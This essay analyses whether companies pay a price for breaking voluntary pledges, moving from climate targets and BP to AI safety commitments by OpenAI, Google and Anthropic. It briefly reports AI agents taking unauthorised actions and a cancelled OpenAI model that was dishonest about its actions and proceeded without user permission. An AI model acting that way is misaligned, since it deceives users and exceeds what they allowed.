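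A pledge separates careful companies from hasty ones only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the reward for making it. Companies were rewarded for announcing climate targets, but the expected penalty for missing them was close to zero. Even if three of 88 failed companies each lost 5% of their share price, the average loss across the 88 would be less than 0.2%. A company with no intention of cutting emissions would therefore still benefit from announcing a target. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which is some sign that companies noticed this.

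### Whether investors believe the targets

Investors appear to learn something from climate targets. Two large studies find that share prices respond to them, though the two studies find opposite effects.

Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, used AI models to find 7,166 climate pledges by American companies in news articles from 2005 to 2023. Share prices rose by 0.14% to 0.34% on average. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements by companies around the world and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days. For a company worth $50 billion, these averages equal a gain of $70 million to $170 million in the first study and a loss of about $118 million in the second.

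The samples differ in ways that might matter, but the differences don't clearly explain why the results have opposite signs. Bauer and colleagues counted only new and actionable commitments to cut a company's direct emissions significantly. The second study included any headline announcing an emission target with a future date, except for announcements made within five days of an earnings report.

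To judge whether anyone believes a pledge, though, it matters less whether prices rose or fell than which pledges moved them. In the first study, prices rose for ambitious pledges and for those that described planned investments, and barely moved for the rest. In the second, prices fell further when the company had long published its emissions or had hired outsiders to check them. In both studies, investors reacted most to the pledges they had most reason to believe. They seem to agree that some companies mean their pledges, but disagree about whether cutting emissions is good for a company.

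Pledges also predicted lower emissions. In the first study, companies that made a pledge emitted about 14% less five years later than companies that made none. In the second, the companies whose share prices fell most later made the largest cuts in emissions relative to output.

The pledges didn't necessarily cause the cuts, and Bauer and colleagues say they don't interpret their results that way. A company that has already decided to close its coal plants may announce a target because of that decision. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, tried to account for this by matching companies that adopted net-zero targets with similar companies that hadn't yet done so. Of the 1,972 large companies they tracked, 70 had adopted net-zero targets in 2019 and 1,236 had in 2024.

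After the matching, emissions still tended to fall once a company had set a target, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, often starting shortly before the company announced its target. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the targets are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". Most of the targets are due around 2050, so a company can do very little for several years without having missed its target.

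A climate target therefore seems to be more a source of information about a company's plans than a constraint on them. Investors can learn from it, but there is much less evidence that it holds a company to its original goal after its plans change.

### Why companies keep targets that nobody enforces

Even so, 61% of the companies with targets for 2020 met them. Many had probably promised what they would have done anyway. As Aldy and colleagues point out, a company that has to pay a carbon price will make some emissions cuts just to save money, and it can announce those cuts as a voluntary target. An outsider who sees only the emissions can't tell how much of the cut was voluntary.

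Other companies may be preparing for laws that don't exist yet. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission moved towards requiring climate disclosures, share prices generally fell, but Jiang and colleagues found that they fell less for companies that already had targets. On this view, a target helps protect a company against future laws, but only if the company actually cuts its emissions.

Some companies also link part of their executives' pay to environmental results. Among companies whose share prices fell when they announced a target, only those with such pay later cut emissions relative to output significantly. An AI company could copy this fairly easily by making an executive's bonus depend on outside testers finishing their work before a release. The executive would then lose money over a skipped test even if no customer heard about it.

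Fear of a backlash may also push companies to meet their climate targets, whether or not the fear is justified. Research described by Trellis found no concrete example of a company losing money because it missed a sustainability goal, but managers still worried about bad press, lawsuits and losing staff. An exaggerated fear can keep a company working toward its targets for a while, but it will probably lose its effect once managers see other companies miss theirs without consequences.

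Strategic selection could also be hiding some penalties. Companies whose emissions had received more news coverage met their targets more often and let fewer of them disappear, as one would expect if the companies most likely to be caught took the most care. But these companies may also differ in other ways, such as having more money to spend on cleaner equipment.

### What people do when they hear about it

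Companies may have gone unpunished because nobody noticed that they missed their targets or because nobody minded. Experiments can separate these explanations because participants always learn that the target was missed.

*CSR Goal Disclosures and Regulatory Mandates* (Fanning, Hatfield and Sealy, 2021) reports the experiment closest to Tomz's design. Participants acting as investors read one of four versions of a company's press release about its social responsibility work. The versions contained a high numerical goal, a low numerical goal, a goal with no number, or no goal. Participants then read what the company had achieved a year later, which was the same in every version.

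Participants were less willing to invest in a company that had missed a high goal than in one that had beaten a low goal. They suspected the company that missed its goal of greenwashing, or making itself look greener than it was. But the researchers found no evidence that missing a high goal was worse than never having set a goal, and so no sign of an audience cost. A vague goal did about as well as a low goal that the company beat. A company looking only at these results would set a low or vague goal.

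Outright accusations of dishonesty do more damage. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. Some read about the industry's voluntary measures, while others read the same text followed by a magazine-style article that called the industry's claims untrustworthy. A control group read about a parliamentary procedure.

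People who read the accusation rated the industry's measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the control group did, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. So the industry was rated lower when it had boasted and was then accused than when people had read nothing about it. Part of the difference must be disapproval of the measures themselves, though, because the article also argued that they did little good.

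The accusation had almost no effect on what people wanted the government to do. Support for strict regulation did not change significantly, and support for compulsory reporting was no higher than in the control group. If people react to AI companies in the same way, breaking a safety pledge could reduce trust in the company without making a new law more likely.

People sound much harsher when pollsters ask them directly. *Americans Agree*, from the American climate policy organisation C2ES (2026), describes an October 2025 poll of 2,000 registered voters. Of those polled, 71% called it opportunistic or simply wrong for companies to step back from climate commitments under political pressure. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and they didn't need to have noticed the retreat themselves, because it was described in the question.

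### BP's very public retreat

In 2020, the oil company BP promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40% within a decade. It openly weakened that promise in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025, when it announced that it would increase production instead.

Shareholders re-elected the chairman, Helge Lund, that April with 75.7% of the vote, down from 95.9% a year earlier, according to Argus Media's *BP defends pivot in face of investor discontent* (2025). Manifest's *Nearly a quarter of BP of investors vote against re-election of chair* (2025) calls the vote against him the largest protest in five years against a director of a FTSE 100 company, one of Britain's biggest listed firms.

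It is hard to say how much of the 20-point drop was a penalty for breaking a promise. *bp Chairman Lund re-elected to board despite protest vote* (Herron, 2025) describes the protest as largely symbolic, because Lund had already said he would leave. He had also backed the company's unsuccessful earlier green strategy, so some shareholders may have voted against him for making the promise rather than for breaking it.

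The reasons that investors published also support different conclusions. PRI, a network of investors that promotes responsible investment, collected some of them. The Norwegian pension company KLP objected that BP had eliminated climate targets without asking shareholders. The French asset manager LBPAM objected that BP's environmental ambitions fell short of LBPAM's own policies, an objection it could also have made to an oil company that had never promised anything.

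BP's next annual meeting, in April 2026, is a better example of how to make a pledge last. The board had dropped its production target on its own authority, but management had to ask shareholders to cancel two resolutions, from 2015 and 2019, that required the company to publish certain information about climate change. Shareholders had passed them as special resolutions, so they were part of BP's constitution and still bound the company, according to its notice on PRI's site. Cancelling them required 75% of the vote, and management got about 47% (Quartz, 2026).

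The new chairman, Albert Manifold, received just under 82% of the vote. Ferman (2026) calls this a clear rebuke in *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*. Shareholders had other complaints at that meeting, including objections to a plan to allow online-only annual meetings. Manifold said there appeared to be overwhelming support for the company's direction.

The formal consequences were mild. ACCR (2026), a shareholder campaign group, explains that under Britain's corporate governance code, a company should consult its shareholders after a vote of 20% or more against management and report back within six months.

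### How AI companies differ

A broken AI safety pledge is much more likely to make the news than a missed climate target. Checking 1,041 climate targets would take a reporter months, but only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models, and journalists, researchers and rivals follow them closely. The penalties FedEx and Kraft Heinz may have suffered could therefore be a better guide to what an AI company would face than the average missed target. AI pledges also tend to fall due sooner, so an executive who promises to test the next model will probably still be in charge when the company releases it. Executives who promised in 2010 to cut emissions by 2020 had often retired by then.

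A missed climate target is easier to identify than a broken AI safety pledge. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so a company that promised a 24% cut and achieved 15% has plainly missed its target. Model safety has no equivalent unit. If almost a third of companies could let a numerical target disappear without any press coverage, a company with a vaguer promise should find it even easier to argue that it never broke its word.

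AI developers also face a stronger temptation to break their pledges than companies with climate targets do. Kellogg Insight's *It's not easy being green* reports that across nearly 10,000 emission-reduction projects at American companies in the 2010s, the median investment was $127,000. Meeting a whole target costs far more than one such project, but missing it rarely gives a company a decisive lead over its competitors. An AI developer might believe that skipping a test would give it such a lead. In the earlier example of a race for a trillion-dollar prize, keeping a pledge cost $50 billion on average. A 5% fall in share price would exceed that cost only if the company was already worth more than $1 trillion.

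## What happened when AI companies missed or withdrew safety pledges

Large AI companies have clearly missed or withdrawn only a few safety pledges, but journalists and critics followed those cases closely. The cases therefore show how people react when they hear about a breach. It is harder to tell whether people objected to the broken promise or to the act itself, and harder still to tell what the company lost.

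### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on this problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Without these sources, outsiders might never have found out.

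The wording left OpenAI some room to argue that it had not broken the promise. The four years would not end until mid-2027, and the promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, not a share of whatever OpenAI acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1% of the total after three years.

In July 2024 five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. Altman soon wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This was a different promise, because a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice could count as a safety effort without helping anyone control an AI system smarter than people. Outsiders couldn't check either promise without figures from OpenAI.

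The senators were reacting to OpenAI's inconsistency, since they asked about a promise that its rivals had not made. But having to answer a letter is a small penalty. In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, up from about $86 billion at the start of the year. Most of them probably cared far more about ChatGPT than about the superalignment team, so the higher valuation is weak evidence about how much the broken promise hurt the company.

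### Google's weapons pledge and its missing safety report

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed both promises from its published principles. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Reporters noticed the same day because they could compare the new principles with the old ones.

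Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7% the next day, which took more than $150 billion off its value. But on the same day as the weapons news, Alphabet had also reported disappointing cloud revenue and announced plans to spend about $75 billion on equipment and buildings that year. Investors had good reason to sell even if they didn't care about weapons, so it's unclear how much of the fall, if any, was a reaction to the weapons news.

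By April, about 300 London employees of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, were reportedly trying to join a union, partly because Google had dropped the pledge and partly because of its ties to the Israeli government. Much of the anger was probably about the policy itself rather than the broken promise, since people who oppose AI weapons would object to Google building them whatever it had promised. Dropping the pledge also made it easier for Google to sell AI to the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million.

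Google's other breach was releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in late March 2025, after promising at the White House and again in Seoul to report publicly on its most powerful models. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model and that a report was "forthcoming". It still hadn't appeared a week later, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google argued that the release was only experimental. It published a short report in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

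Two critics interviewed by Nolan and Kahn objected for different reasons. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that late safety reports were especially disappointing because the companies had volunteered to produce them. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Her objection would apply equally to a company that had promised nothing, while Bankston's was that companies had not done what they promised.

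Embarrassment may have helped get the missing report published. Journalists asked about it within days, and Google then released it. But Google had already said the report was coming, so the coverage may only have led Google to publish it sooner. Publishing a report also costs very little compared with withholding a profitable model.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic made a much more demanding promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of danger and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company weakened this promise over time.

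| Version | What Anthropic promised if its safeguards weren't ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause training or delay release, except perhaps in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not to train or release the model, though it might lower its requirements if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay only if it clearly has the lead, or if all competitors with similar models can show that they have contained the risk |
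| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clearer statement that it is free to pause at other times |

Anthropic had already dropped some smaller promises. In October 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, according to Anthropic (2026). In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each danger level before it developed models at the level below. Anthropic noted the withdrawal in its list of changes, but the withdrawal got more attention two months later, when a freelance journalist wrote about it.

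Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. It now lists the precautions it plans to take itself separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry precautions are more demanding, such as protecting models from theft by the most capable governments, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic develops a model that can automate AI research while a reckless rival is three months behind. Anthropic doesn't have a secure lead, and its rival hasn't contained the risk, so neither promise applies. Anthropic said this kind of situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

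In return, the company took on new duties, including regular risk reports. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger rivals pose anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

Anthropic made the change mainly because it was concerned about less careful rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

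### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its version, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He defended the rewrite in a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

According to Karnofsky, the original plan was partly that a company would say publicly which safeguards it needed before training a dangerous model, then work hard to have them ready because falling short would be embarrassing. He didn't think this required an unbreakable promise. He also says that a voluntary pause was never his main hope, and that METR had suggested from the start that companies include escape clauses.

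Karnofsky believes the plan worked when the goal was difficult but achievable. Anthropic had promised to make it much harder to trick its models into helping people build biological weapons. Keeping that promise took researchers, engineers and sales staff, many of whom had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not have managed it without something like the policy.

The plan worked badly when the goal was out of reach. Staff understood the old policy to require protection against theft by governments once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so much that it would amount to a pause.

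A promise to stop work if a model is found to be dangerous can also distort the tests, because it gives the company's staff a strong reason to find that the model isn't dangerous. Karnofsky expects more honest risk assessments now that Anthropic can report a serious danger without having to pause.

This is a good argument, but it applies to any promise in which the company judges its own models. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and let outside experts decide when a model had become dangerous. Those experts would have been under less pressure to give a convenient answer.

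Karnofsky also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. A company leading the race can propose a mutual pause more credibly than one that has dropped out. He says some unilateral pauses might still be wise, but that he can't confidently define the right conditions in advance.

He wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. But a pledge can earn goodwill from people who want a firm promise only if it gives that impression.

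### Mowshowitz's criticism

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, credits Anthropic with admitting that it would not keep its promise to pause before it had to break it. He also says that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause only because it had once said it would. But he argues that the company should face consequences for breaking its word, even if it was right to do so, because people relied on the promise and Anthropic benefited from that.

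Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. This is an unusually clear example of people objecting to the inconsistency and not to the policy change. They also have other objections, though. Habryka would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models altogether, and would presumably say so even if it had never promised anything.

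The dispute is partly about how firm the promise was. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier online discussion, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. He now says that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

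Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new policy but concedes that the original text and many of his colleagues' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He says this showed poor judgement and deserves criticism, including of himself. Karnofsky accepts that some people may have relied on the promise, but is surprised by how few have given specific examples.

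Mowshowitz also rejects the argument that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy. The escape clause in version 2 covered the case where a rival reached a danger level first, when any extra risk from Anthropic would be small. Version 3 allows Anthropic to reach that level first. A careful reader of the old clause would have expected exceptions, but probably not this one.

The change also made Mowshowitz less willing to believe Anthropic's next promise. When Kaplan said the company was committed to matching its rivals' safety measures if they all did the right thing, Mowshowitz objected to the word "committed". He thinks Anthropic should now say only that it intends to do things. In their survey, Levy and colleagues found a similar loss of trust in future promises.

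One of his readers was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the idea of safety. This is the comparison that defines an audience cost. If the reader's impression is right, Anthropic ended up worse off with this audience by making the promise and dropping it than if it had cared less from the beginning. But it is one person's impression, and OpenAI had also made and weakened promises.

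### What Anthropic did after the revision

Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, weakened a promise to show complete reports to all employees with ordinary security clearance. Anthropic now has to show them to only 200 employees. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer insiders can notice if a report leaves something out.

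Anthropic has met some of its new public goals. One was to build a system that could find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's case for difficult but achievable goals, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

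Anthropic also paused some of its work without any promise that clearly required it. After disclosing in July that its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, the company suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI had paused some work too. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of an open letter calling for slower development. If so, public pressure influenced both companies even though neither was trying to avoid breaking a promise.

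In June Anthropic again argued that a company would achieve little by pausing alone (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*), but on 30 November it announced its own delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can keep training a model and using it internally.

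Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of $70 billion if the company was worth about $1 trillion. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company hasn't confirmed. Some investors may have bought shares because of the rumours, or because they took the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward caution, just as Alphabet's fall was weak evidence that they punish broken pledges.

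Mowshowitz had promised in April to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Whether six weeks is long enough is debatable, and how much Anthropic will lose isn't known yet. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he says that the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts in the short term and sometimes doesn't.

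The delay didn't restore the old promise. Version 3.4 was still the current policy on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). A rival could see that Anthropic had been willing to wait, but had no unconditional promise that it would do so again.

### Weaker pledges elsewhere, and resignations

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

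Seven outside reviewers had graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents. Several of the reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, so a different panel might have given higher grades. But it is easier to establish whether a company weakened its wording than what grade it deserves.

Anthropic still came first, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. A broken promise evidently didn't outweigh everything else the reviewers considered. Customers who wanted to punish Anthropic would also have had trouble finding a better alternative, since the other leading companies had weakened their commitments too. When several companies weaken their commitments, each may lose fewer customers than if it had done so alone.

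Some employees have resigned over safety, but usually not over a particular broken pledge. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, came closest in May 2024, when he complained that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought continuing to develop advanced AI was reckless, whether or not it broke a pledge. On the day the company's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so losing a few researchers may hardly affect its output. The loss could be serious, though, if they were hard to replace or persuaded others not to join.

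### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies have also kept to their stated limits when doing so hurt their business. Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Its model Claude became the first frontier model approved for the government's classified networks, according to an analysis from Fudan University. In February 2026, Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons led to the federal ban and the supply-chain designation.

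Anthropic stood to lose much more than the contract. Its finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because other customers might also leave. This was a forecast, and Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its losses because it was suing for relief. The break with the military was also less complete than the ban implies. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's technology during its war on Iran.

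Anthropic gained users at about the same time. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The next day, 28 February, Claude reached the top of Apple's American download chart. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that downloads of Claude in the United States rose by 51% that day, while the number of people deleting ChatGPT rose by 295%.

These figures show that many users can react quickly to an AI company's actions. But a one-day jump could come from a fairly small number of people, many of whom may never pay for the product. It also isn't clear that they were rewarding Anthropic for keeping a promise. People who dislike autonomous weapons might have been just as pleased with a company that had made no promise but refused to build them.

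The timing makes it even less likely that consistency was the main attraction. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause only four days before reaching the top of the chart. Either the new users hadn't heard about the change, or they cared more about surveillance and weapons than about a promise to stop training dangerous models.

### OpenAI's scrapped release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. It was still better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help (Zeff (2026), *OpenAI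 Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

The cancellation is more convincing evidence of caution than a new promise would have been, because OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from a better model. But it doesn't show that an audience cost made the company hold back. OpenAI's own researchers found the problems, and outsiders might not have known that a release broke a pledge. A model that deceives its users and acts without permission could also have driven customers away, so cancelling it may have been good business.

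Chris Van Hollen, a US senator who had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, welcomed the decision, but it did not persuade him that the company could regulate itself. Without compulsory standards and testing, he said, the public was just trusting AI companies to do the right thing. OpenAI's handling of other incidents, which involved its models in June, probably didn't help. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (BBC, 2026) reports that they had become public only the week before.

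### Growth doesn't show that the cost was zero

Anthropic did well financially after it dropped its commitment to pause. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

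But nobody knows how an identical company that had never made the promise would have done. Suppose the revision cost Anthropic 2% of its revenue. Without that loss, its revenue for the quarter would have been about $17.1 billion, and it would have grown by 48% instead of 45%. The company would have lost more than $340 million, but nobody could tell that from the 45% growth figure.

The dispute with the Pentagon makes the comparison harder because it reached a crisis in the same week. Customers who arrived because of the dispute could easily have outnumbered any who left over the revised policy. Better models and growing demand for AI would also have hidden a modest loss of customers.

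Strategic selection is another difficulty, because Anthropic was more likely to drop its promise if it expected the penalty to be bearable. The mild consequences of this revision therefore can't show what would have happened if the company had trained a clearly dangerous model while the promise was still in force.

### Anger doesn't show that it was large

Posting an angry message takes little effort, and many of the people who did it were never going to buy or cancel anything. Some had also expected the promise to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy. Critics who never trusted a company have no trust to withdraw, but they may still persuade others.

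A lot of the later criticism of Anthropic was about things other than its promise to pause. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some researchers who broke with the company argued that it had brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself, which they might have said even if it had never made the promise.

The penalty could also come from legislators. Bankston responded to Google's missing report by saying that lawmakers should impose transparency rules that companies couldn't avoid. About five months later, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model. There were many other reasons for the law, so it would be wrong to treat it as punishment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also applies to companies that had published their reports on time.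 When a company provokes a new law by breaking a pledge, all its competitors share the burden, so the prospect of legislation deters it less than the prospect of losing its own customers.

Recruitment may be a better place to look for a penalty. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. The company could compare the share of its job offers that safety researchers accepted before and after February 2026, and check whether OpenAI and Google saw the same change. If acceptances fell from 80% to 70% at Anthropic and stayed the same elsewhere, it would hire 20 fewer researchers for every 200 offers. The loss would not show in its revenue for years, but it could matter a great deal to a company that depends on a few hundred specialists.
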